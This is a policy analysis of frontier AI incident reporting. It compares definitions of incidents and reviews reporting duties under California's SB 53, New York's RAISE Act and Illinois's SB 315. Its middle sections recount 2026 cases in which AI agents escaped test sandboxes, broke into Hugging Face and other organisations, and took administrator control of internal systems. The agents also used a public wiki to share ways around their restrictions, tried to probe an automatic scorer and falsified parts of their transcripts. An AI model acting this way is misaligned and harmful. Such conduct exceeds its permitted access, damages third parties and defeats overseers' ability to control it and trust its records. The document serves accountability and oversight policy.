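# Frontier AI incident reporting: what US state and EU laws miss, and how the gaps could be closed

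## What counts as an AI incident, and why report one?

AI incident reporting means telling someone outside the team responsible, usually a public authority, that an AI system has caused or nearly caused harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had systems for this. The practice is new for general-purpose AI (models like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which people can use for almost any task). Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found reporting mandates for such models in only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, as of July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

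The state and EU laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, though each law defines that group differently, by computing power or revenue. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires these developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's RAISE Act, which uses California's definition of a reportable incident, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law on frontier AI to include incident reporting. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those providers.

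Those quoted terms are narrow legal categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the California, New York and EU laws never define the word "incident" on its own. The two best-known definitions come from other sources, and they conflict.

### Harm, near miss and hazard

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent, a model that can run commands and browse the web on its own. The test takes place on a closed network, but somebody has left a gap in the firewall. The gap is a hazard, which means a condition that could lead to harm. If the agent finds the gap and starts probing a hospital's server, but an engineer notices and stops it, that is a near miss. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether because of a safeguard, a person or luck. If nobody stops the agent and the hospital loses its records,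 the event has caused actual harm. Wei and Heim use "incident" for both near misses and events that cause harm, and keep "hazard" for conditions like the firewall gap.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions often find their way into national law, draws the line elsewhere. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, reserve "AI incident" for events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. They list the kinds of harm that count:

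- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these is an "AI hazard", and Perset and Aranda explicitly include near misses. So the OECD's definition covers both things that happened, like the agent probing the hospital, and existing conditions, like the gap in the firewall.

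The OECD defines harm broadly. Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, and psychological harm counts as harm to health. An event can be an incident even before the model is on the market, if it causes harm. Perset and Aranda give the example of a developer that infringes copyright by training on proprietary material.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, also counts near harms as incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Roughly, a system played a part if the same harm would not have happened without it. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record public claims without ruling on whether each one is true. They classify a danger that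 has not yet produced an event separately, as an "issue".

Atherton and McGregor count an event as a "near harm" only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event stopped by a built-in safeguard that worked as designed does not qualify. The table lists cases from their guide and from the AI Incident Database's examples, and shows how the OECD's wording appears to classify each one.

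| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous car kills a pedestrian | Incident | Incident |
| A victim of a voice-cloning scam is about to send money, and a bank employee steps in | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if injury was plausible |
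| Researchers show that small changes to street signs fool an AI system, and nobody has exploited this | Issue | Hazard |

The example of the robot that shuts itself down matters most for frontier developers. When a test environment keeps an agent contained, or an automatic monitor halts one halfway through a break-in, a built-in safeguard has worked, so the database would normally leave the event out. Under its guide, editors also exclude by default any model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequences, though they may make exceptions. This is reasonable for an archive of real-world harm, which would otherwise fill up with software defects. But it means the database would normally not record an attempt that safeguards stopped, even if the next attempt might get through. The OECD's category would include all such attempts, but it would give a blocked break-in the same label as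 a theoretical weakness.

### Where in a model's life an incident can happen

The earliest stage is training, when the developer is still shaping the model, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. In one possible incident, a model practising programming problems finds an unfiltered route to the internet and uses it to fetch the answers. The engineers running the training job can see this if they keep logs and read them, but hardly anyone else can.

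Evaluation comes next, though developers also test models during training. Evaluators often test a model in a closed environment with some safeguards switched off, to learn what it can do. In November 2026, Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* referred to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The developer and any outside evaluator it has brought in can see such an event. The platform's owner may notice an intrusion but would have no way of knowing that an AI system was behind it.

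Incidents can also occur during internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. For example, a coding agent with an employee's access rights might switch off a monitoring program because the program is slowing its work. Only staff can notice such an incident, because there are no customers to complain and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

After a model's public release, more people are in a position to notice an incident. Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million financial scam in which criminals used general-purpose AI. An event like that has a victim, probably involves a bank and the police, and eventually reaches a journalist. But no one sees everything at this stage either. Sidhu and colleagues describe the signs of harm as scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the firms that build products on a model. They also cite a study of failures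 in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

According to a study that Wei and Heim discuss, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems also contribute. The extra channels help because pilots, controllers and airport staff each see part of what happened. For incidents before an AI model's release, extra channels would help less because nearly all the witnesses work for one company. Learning about those incidents depends on whether the company must report them and whether its employees can speak up if it does not.

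Much of the writing on AI incident reporting focuses on released models. Wei and Heim class reporting as a post-deployment measure, and Sidhu and colleagues limit their discussion of monitoring to systems already in production. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested before the state passed SB 53, likewise presents "adverse event reporting" as a way to watch what models do once people are using them.

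### What a report is for

People want incident reports for at least four reasons: to respond to an emergency, to learn from failures, to hold someone accountable, and to gather evidence for future rules. Each purpose requires a different document, as in the example of the agent and the hospital. Suppose the agent got in late on a Saturday.

The hospital needs a phone call that night telling it which machines the agent reached, whether the agent is still running and how to shut it out. The explanation can come later, because a report that waits for one will arrive too late to help. Sidhu and colleagues note that SB 53 shortens its deadline for urgent cases, from the usual 15 days to 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

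Other developers, who may have the same gap in their own firewalls, can wait a few weeks for a report, but they need the full chain of causes: the faulty setting, what the agent tried first, and why the monitor was slow. Candid accounts from the company's engineers are far more useful to them than the company's name, and confidentiality is one way to get such accounts. Bommasani and colleagues describe how, in American aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the FAA so that people do not have to report to their own regulator.

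An authority deciding whether to penalise the company needs to know, above all, who approved the test and whether anyone had warned them. It also needs records that the company cannot quietly revise, whether or not the company is willing to be candid.

This one report is of little use to a legislator thinking about new rules, who needs many reports, from every company, that record the same facts in the same way. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a format for such reports. It narrows 88 possible criteria from four existing frameworks to 29, of which seven are mandatory. Companies would also have to count incidents in the same way for a total to mean much, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Bommasani and colleagues say a reporting system can also help rule-makers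 by revealing new sources of risk that no regulator had thought to specify.

Some of these demands are easy to reconcile. A short notice on the night and a full account a month later would serve both the hospital and the other developers. Learning and accountability are harder to combine, because an engineer who expects a fine will write less, or nothing, even with more time. Wei and Heim found that this is why few systems pursue both aims in practice, and they suggest that governments may need several systems with one aim each. But Bommasani and colleagues warn that too many separate channels tire out the people who must report.

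### What public databases can and cannot see

Public databases already collect AI incidents without relying on reporting laws. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in September 2024, drawn from over 3,000 third-party reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The OECD runs an automated counterpart, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same thing into "events". Language models sort the AI-related events, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and everything else, and then check each article separately. This leaves somewhere between ten and thirty events a day (the OECD gives both figures).

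Both collections rely on information that is already public. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look first for primary documents such as court filings, regulators' notices and company disclosures, then for independent journalism. They accept a first-hand post on social media if it is the only direct evidence. An event inside a developer can therefore enter the archive only after the company has published it, an employee has leaked it, or an outsider has been affected and found out why. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. It plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would cover more incidents but still miss those that nobody outside the company has heard of.

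For the same reason, a database's total is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Ten entries about one developer and none about another could mean that the first is careless, or that it is the only one that publishes its incidents. The OECD's monitor can also count one event more than once. It collects articles on an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. A company that discloses a breach in instalments could easily appear to have had several.

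Entries in the independent databases often contain too little detail to learn from. To work out why an agent misbehaved, an investigator needs the record of its actions, its permissions and any recent changes to them, and the company's own account of who approved what. News articles rarely contain these details. Sidhu and colleagues treat keeping such material as a basic function of monitoring. Wei and Heim call the independent databases a good first step, but find that they often lack the information needed for safety learning and have little backing from industry and government. Eight of the nine safety-critical American industries they examined have reporting systems that go beyond independent databases.

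## What happened in 2026, and who was told?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents run by at least three developers entered computer systems without authorisation. The best-documented cases happened during training or evaluation, where outsiders can see little. The public first heard of these cases from a victim, volunteer researchers or the developers themselves, rather than from a regulator.

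Some of the disclosures led to others. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its test records, and it found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems.

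### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of the Hugging Face case. In July the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents on a closed network, with the safeguards it uses in its products switched off.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack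 on Hugging Face.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and broke into an application that a customer of the hosting company Modal was running. OpenAI says two of its models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had earlier reported three models, citing Bloomberg.

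Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published a post about it before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its internal network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its clean-up, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. This was how OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible, a detail that the blogger Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and told the public on 21 July.

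In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But the company's own alert, on 19 July, was triggered by agents taking over parts of its infrastructure, not by the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI later described the takeover as a separate chain of events. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created for themselves.

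Agents had in fact been misbehaving for two months, and OpenAI's staff had noticed some of it. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

- On 8 May, during a training run, an agent tried to get onto the internet to finish a task that it could not complete offline. The attempt failed.
- On 13 May an agent in another training run used a Hugging Face user's access key, which was already exposed online, to look for a file.
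- By 26 May agents had got onto the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and going online when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the cybersecurity evaluation and saw that agents were passing messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
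- On 5 July, after an internal software service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, told the vendor about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face began four days after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The events of 27 June support this harsher account, because the evaluation continued even though responders roughly understood what the agents were doing.

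It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew". An internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. Responders knew on 5 July that agents had seized an internal system. The company linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. A legal deadline that runs from discovery, such as California's 15-day deadline, could arguably start on any of these dates, which span almost eight weeks.

OpenAI's public account also changed as the company disclosed more. On 21 July it described one of the models as "pre-release". On 28 July it clarified that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, plus a few more during other evaluations, and said it was notifying the services' owners. On 5 August it presented more of the story, including the incidents in training, at Black Hat, a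 security conference. People who relied on the first statement therefore could not have known that the trouble had started in training.

OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their account of the agents' behaviour is more reliable because they had access to over a thousand transcripts. However, their data did not capture all of the relevant activity, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts. Wijk and colleagues also could not establish what OpenAI knew in May, because the company's own handling of the incident was outside the agreed scope of their report.

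### Anthropic's three break-ins

Anthropic began reviewing its old cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It went through 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found six runs, involving three models, in which Claude had broken into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest cases to April.

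Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to defeat any barrier to get online. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open, although Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models' task was to break into fictional targets, and they treated the real companies they came across as part of the exercise.

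In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same company in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, and it continued the attack. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. The package ran on 15 systems, including one belonging to a security company. The model took that company's credentials and used them to gain further access. In the remaining case, an internal research model compromised one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

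Anthropic contacted Irregular and the victims on Monday 27 July, three days after it found the incidents. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached only two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, and elsewhere in the post Anthropic says that the affected organisations had not detected the activity. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, mentions the two unaware victims, which could suggest, without support from Anthropic's post, that the third had detected its break-in.

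There may also have been more than three victims. The package ran on 14 systems besides the security company's. Anthropic says it notified the registry's team and gave them the technical details needed to recognise the attack, but it does not say whether anyone told the owners of the 14 other systems. Those owners may not have been harmed, and some of the machines may have been automated scanners, but someone would have to check.

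Anthropic moved quickly once it knew about the break-ins, but the earliest ones had gone unnoticed for about three months by Anthropic, its contractor Irregular and, it seems, the victims. Anthropic says that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. It describes its July review as proactive, and nobody had complained, but it also says that OpenAI's public disclosure prompted the review. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have looked until much later.

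Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). That distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but it matters less to the company whose database Claude got into, which needed to be told either way.

### The German wiki

Volunteers, not OpenAI, made the next big case public. In late August, researchers from the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour and found that OpenAI's agents had turned DseWiki into a message board. DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language website for programmers that anyone can edit, though hardly anyone still used it.

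The researchers published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They say that OpenAI had probably given the agents a timed web research task. OpenAI had meant the agents only to read websites, but they found a way to write on them and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers could not tell whether this happened in training or in an evaluation, because they could see only what the agents had posted.

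Willison, summarising the researchers' timeline, dates the first test edits, on another wiki, to 11 May and the first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, and dropped to zero on 22 June. A last burst followed on 1 and 2 July. News reports say the episode lasted six weeks or two months, probably depending on whether they count from the first posts on DseWiki or from the test edits.

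The totals differ too. The researchers found about 18,000 posts, while Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, relaying a Reuters report, put the number of edits on DseWiki at more than 15,000. The totals may differ because the researchers collected posts from more than one site. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributed the 18,000 messages to agents using 3,700 different names. The number of agents may be different, because the agents chose their own names.

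Indirect evidence first linked the posts to OpenAI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that about half of the usernames appeared to refer to the company. Server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees later visited the site. OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. Within days it confirmed on X that the agents were its own, according to 24 Chasa's *„ОупънЕйАй“ призна за злоупотреби на нейни агенти с германски сайт*, a Bulgarian report citing the German press agency DPA.

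Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. The researchers' best guess is that employees discovered the activity in June, a day before it dropped off. Reuters reported that the company learned of it only some weeks before September, and that executives chose to keep quiet amid the fallout from the Hugging Face case. Both accounts could be true if engineers shut down a misbehaving run in June and senior staff heard about it in August. The Hugging Face case shows that such a delay is possible at OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence that it happened here.

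Reuters also reported that some employees who wanted to investigate the wiki closely had met resistance, including from the company's legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. That is a reasonable argument for leaving the wiki out of that report, but it does not explain why OpenAI had not published a separate notice about the wiki, which it could have done at any time after finding out.

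One reason may be that nobody had agreed what kind of event this was. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called it a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Anyone could edit the site, and none of the accounts describes a data theft on the scale of the one at Hugging Face. But the agents were publicly doing something OpenAI had tried to prevent, and they kept going after a moderator started deleting their posts. After the story broke, OpenAI announced new guidelines for disclosing incidents that fall short of a conventional cyberattack.

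### Other agents, other websites

Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that researchers had already found agent activity on 12 more websites, some of it before and some after the dates in the original findings. The researchers believed that these were not the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. These agents had permission to browse the web, so they did not need to break out of a closed network first. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites.

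Volunteers could make these discoveries only because the agents posted in public and the websites kept the posts. The wiki's archive saved only edits above a certain length, and some deleted pages are permanently lost. If an agent had sent its messages somewhere private, volunteers would have had nothing to find.

OpenAI had disclosed another escape on 20 July, the day before its Hugging Face announcement, and this time it was the first to announce the incident. According to KQED, the company had paused a pre-release model after the model got out of its closed environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

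As of KQED's report in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed nothing similar, though KQED pointed out that they might still have had such incidents. In September Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted Meta among the developers whose systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems.

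### Which authorities heard, and when

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face. KQED, which reported the statement, did not name the authorities or say when OpenAI had contacted them, so it is unclear whether any of them knew about the attack before the public did.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, California's reporting law. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta and DseWiki cases either. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for records and received little.

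In its post of 30 July, Anthropic gives some detail about whom it contacted: the contractor, the victims, the package registry and METR, with which it was discussing an outside review. It doesn't mention any public authority, though it may have told one without saying so.

By 8 September, the European Commission had received an official report from OpenAI on the wiki case and had begun looking into it, according to LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that drew on Euronews. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP story, also reported the EU inquiry. LB.ua does not date OpenAI's report, so it is unclear whether the Commission received it before the volunteers made the case public on 4 September.

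Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who wrote the state's first AI safety bill, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory requirements. The one formal report to a named regulator went to a place with a reporting duty that could plausibly apply. This suggests the duty may have worked, but a single report without a date is weak evidence.

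The table covers the three cases with the fullest public record.

| Case and stage | First to notice | When the developer knew | When the victim knew | Authorities told | When the public knew | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face: evaluation, July | Hugging Face | Warning signs from late May; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection; OpenAI told it whose agents they were on 20 July | Law enforcement and others, unnamed and undated | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | Not SB 53, according to Cal OES |
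| Anthropic and three organisations: evaluation, from April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July for those Anthropic could reach | None named | 30 July, from Anthropic | Not SB 53, according to Mission Local |
| OpenAI and DseWiki: training or evaluation, May to July | A site moderator, on 2 June | June on the researchers' guess; weeks before September according to Reuters | Moderator saw the posts from 2 June | European Commission, by 8 September | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters | Not SB 53, according to Mission Local; LB.ua cites a duty under the EU AI Act |

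## What must be reported in California, New York and Illinois?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. New York and Illinois copied its definition of a critical safety incident, so how California officials classified the attack matters there too.

### Who must report in California

SB 53's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

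SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents regardless of their revenue, but its civil penalty applies only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with wealthy investors and few customers could train a model above the computing threshold, fail to report an incident and face no civil penalty under SB 53.

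Developers must also report incidents involving unreleased models. The definition of a critical safety incident is not limited to released models, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, but that alone did not exempt the attack from reporting.

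### The four kinds of critical safety incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of these descriptions (the labels are shorthand, not the law's own terms):

- Weight theft: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.
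- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

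The second and fourth descriptions depend on what "catastrophic risk" means. SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident to which a frontier model materially contributes. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The model must also have done at least one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

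Except for deception, then, nothing is reportable until somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state unless the theft led to an injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an Institute for Law and AI analysis, calls this an exceptionally high bar for a requirement that imposes so little burden. It also points out that if companies report only mass casualties and huge losses, governments will learn little they didn't already know.

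Legislators chose this threshold deliberately. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis written 18 days before the governor signed the law, lists changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Deception is the only category in the final law with no harm requirement, so it is the only one that can give early warning.

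SB 53's whistleblower section defines "critical safety incident" slightly more widely. Under that definition, weight theft also counts if it causes property damage, and the model need not be above the computing threshold. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, since protection extends to staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't change what their employer must report. The mismatch may be a drafting oversight.

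SB 53 does not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", though both terms can decide whether a company has to report.

### Deadlines, confidentiality and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to an online portal for this, which members of the public can also use. A report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether internal use was involved. The developer may add information later but doesn't have to. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

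If the developer finds that someone could soon die or be seriously hurt because of a critical safety incident, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This need not be Cal OES. Read literally, the rule applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent has escaped its developer's control and is interfering with a hospital's ventilators, while nurses keep the patients breathing by hand. Because the loss of control has not yet injured anyone, the 24-hour rule would not apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer, even though this is the kind of emergency the rule seems meant for. A court might refuse to read the law so strictly, and a sensible company would call for help anyway.

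Reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use it to obtain them. Cal OES and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after seriously considering trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victim of an attack, or other developers whose systems may have the same weakness.

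The public will get some information through an annual summary, in which Cal OES must anonymise and combine the reports it has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's official listing. Since only a handful of companies train models this large, Cal OES may have to leave out much of the detail to keep the companies anonymous.

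Only the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report. The penalty for each violation depends on how serious it is, up to $1 million.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

The main difference is the deadline, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had proposed California's terms, which also require a report only once an incident has definitely occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes how legislative leaders won the shorter deadline and extended the duty to incidents that a company reasonably believes have happened.

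New York kept both changes when it rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law more closely. The rewrite became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). Under the official text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start either when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

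Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline and a reasonable-belief standard for reporting. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Some of its other requirements, including safety frameworks and audits, start a year later.

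| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California |
| What they must report | Weight theft, catastrophic harm, loss of control, deception | Same definition | Same definition |
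| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Usual recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
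| First annual summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois will also charge large developers for the cost of running the system and require them to name three contact people, which should help officials reach someone quickly. California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

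Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but the law does not tell auditors to look for unreported incidents. The audit covers only the section on safety frameworks and related disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would check whether a company follows its own published plan for identifying and responding to incidents, and might find an unreported incident that way.

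All three laws allow the state to let developers follow a future federal reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports that developers send to federal authorities. California would not, so Cal OES could stop receiving incident reports directly if it approved a federal substitute. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it requires independent audits of incident reporting, which Illinois's own law does not require.

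In the Hugging Face case, a shorter deadline could have led to a report before the attack began. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. If New York's rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report this by 8 July, three days before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Both deadlines assume that the takeover was a critical safety incident, which is as doubtful as it is for the attack itself.

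### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. The agents took credentials and private code, but nobody has reported that they took a frontier model's weights, which rules out weight theft. Loss of control is ruled out because nobody was injured, even though most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of agents that were breaking into another company.

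The incident partly fits the category of catastrophic harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as catastrophic conduct. But the attack caused no deaths or serious injuries, and nothing suggests that it cost anywhere near $1 billion. The same attack on a hospital network or payment system might have qualified if it had caused enough harm.

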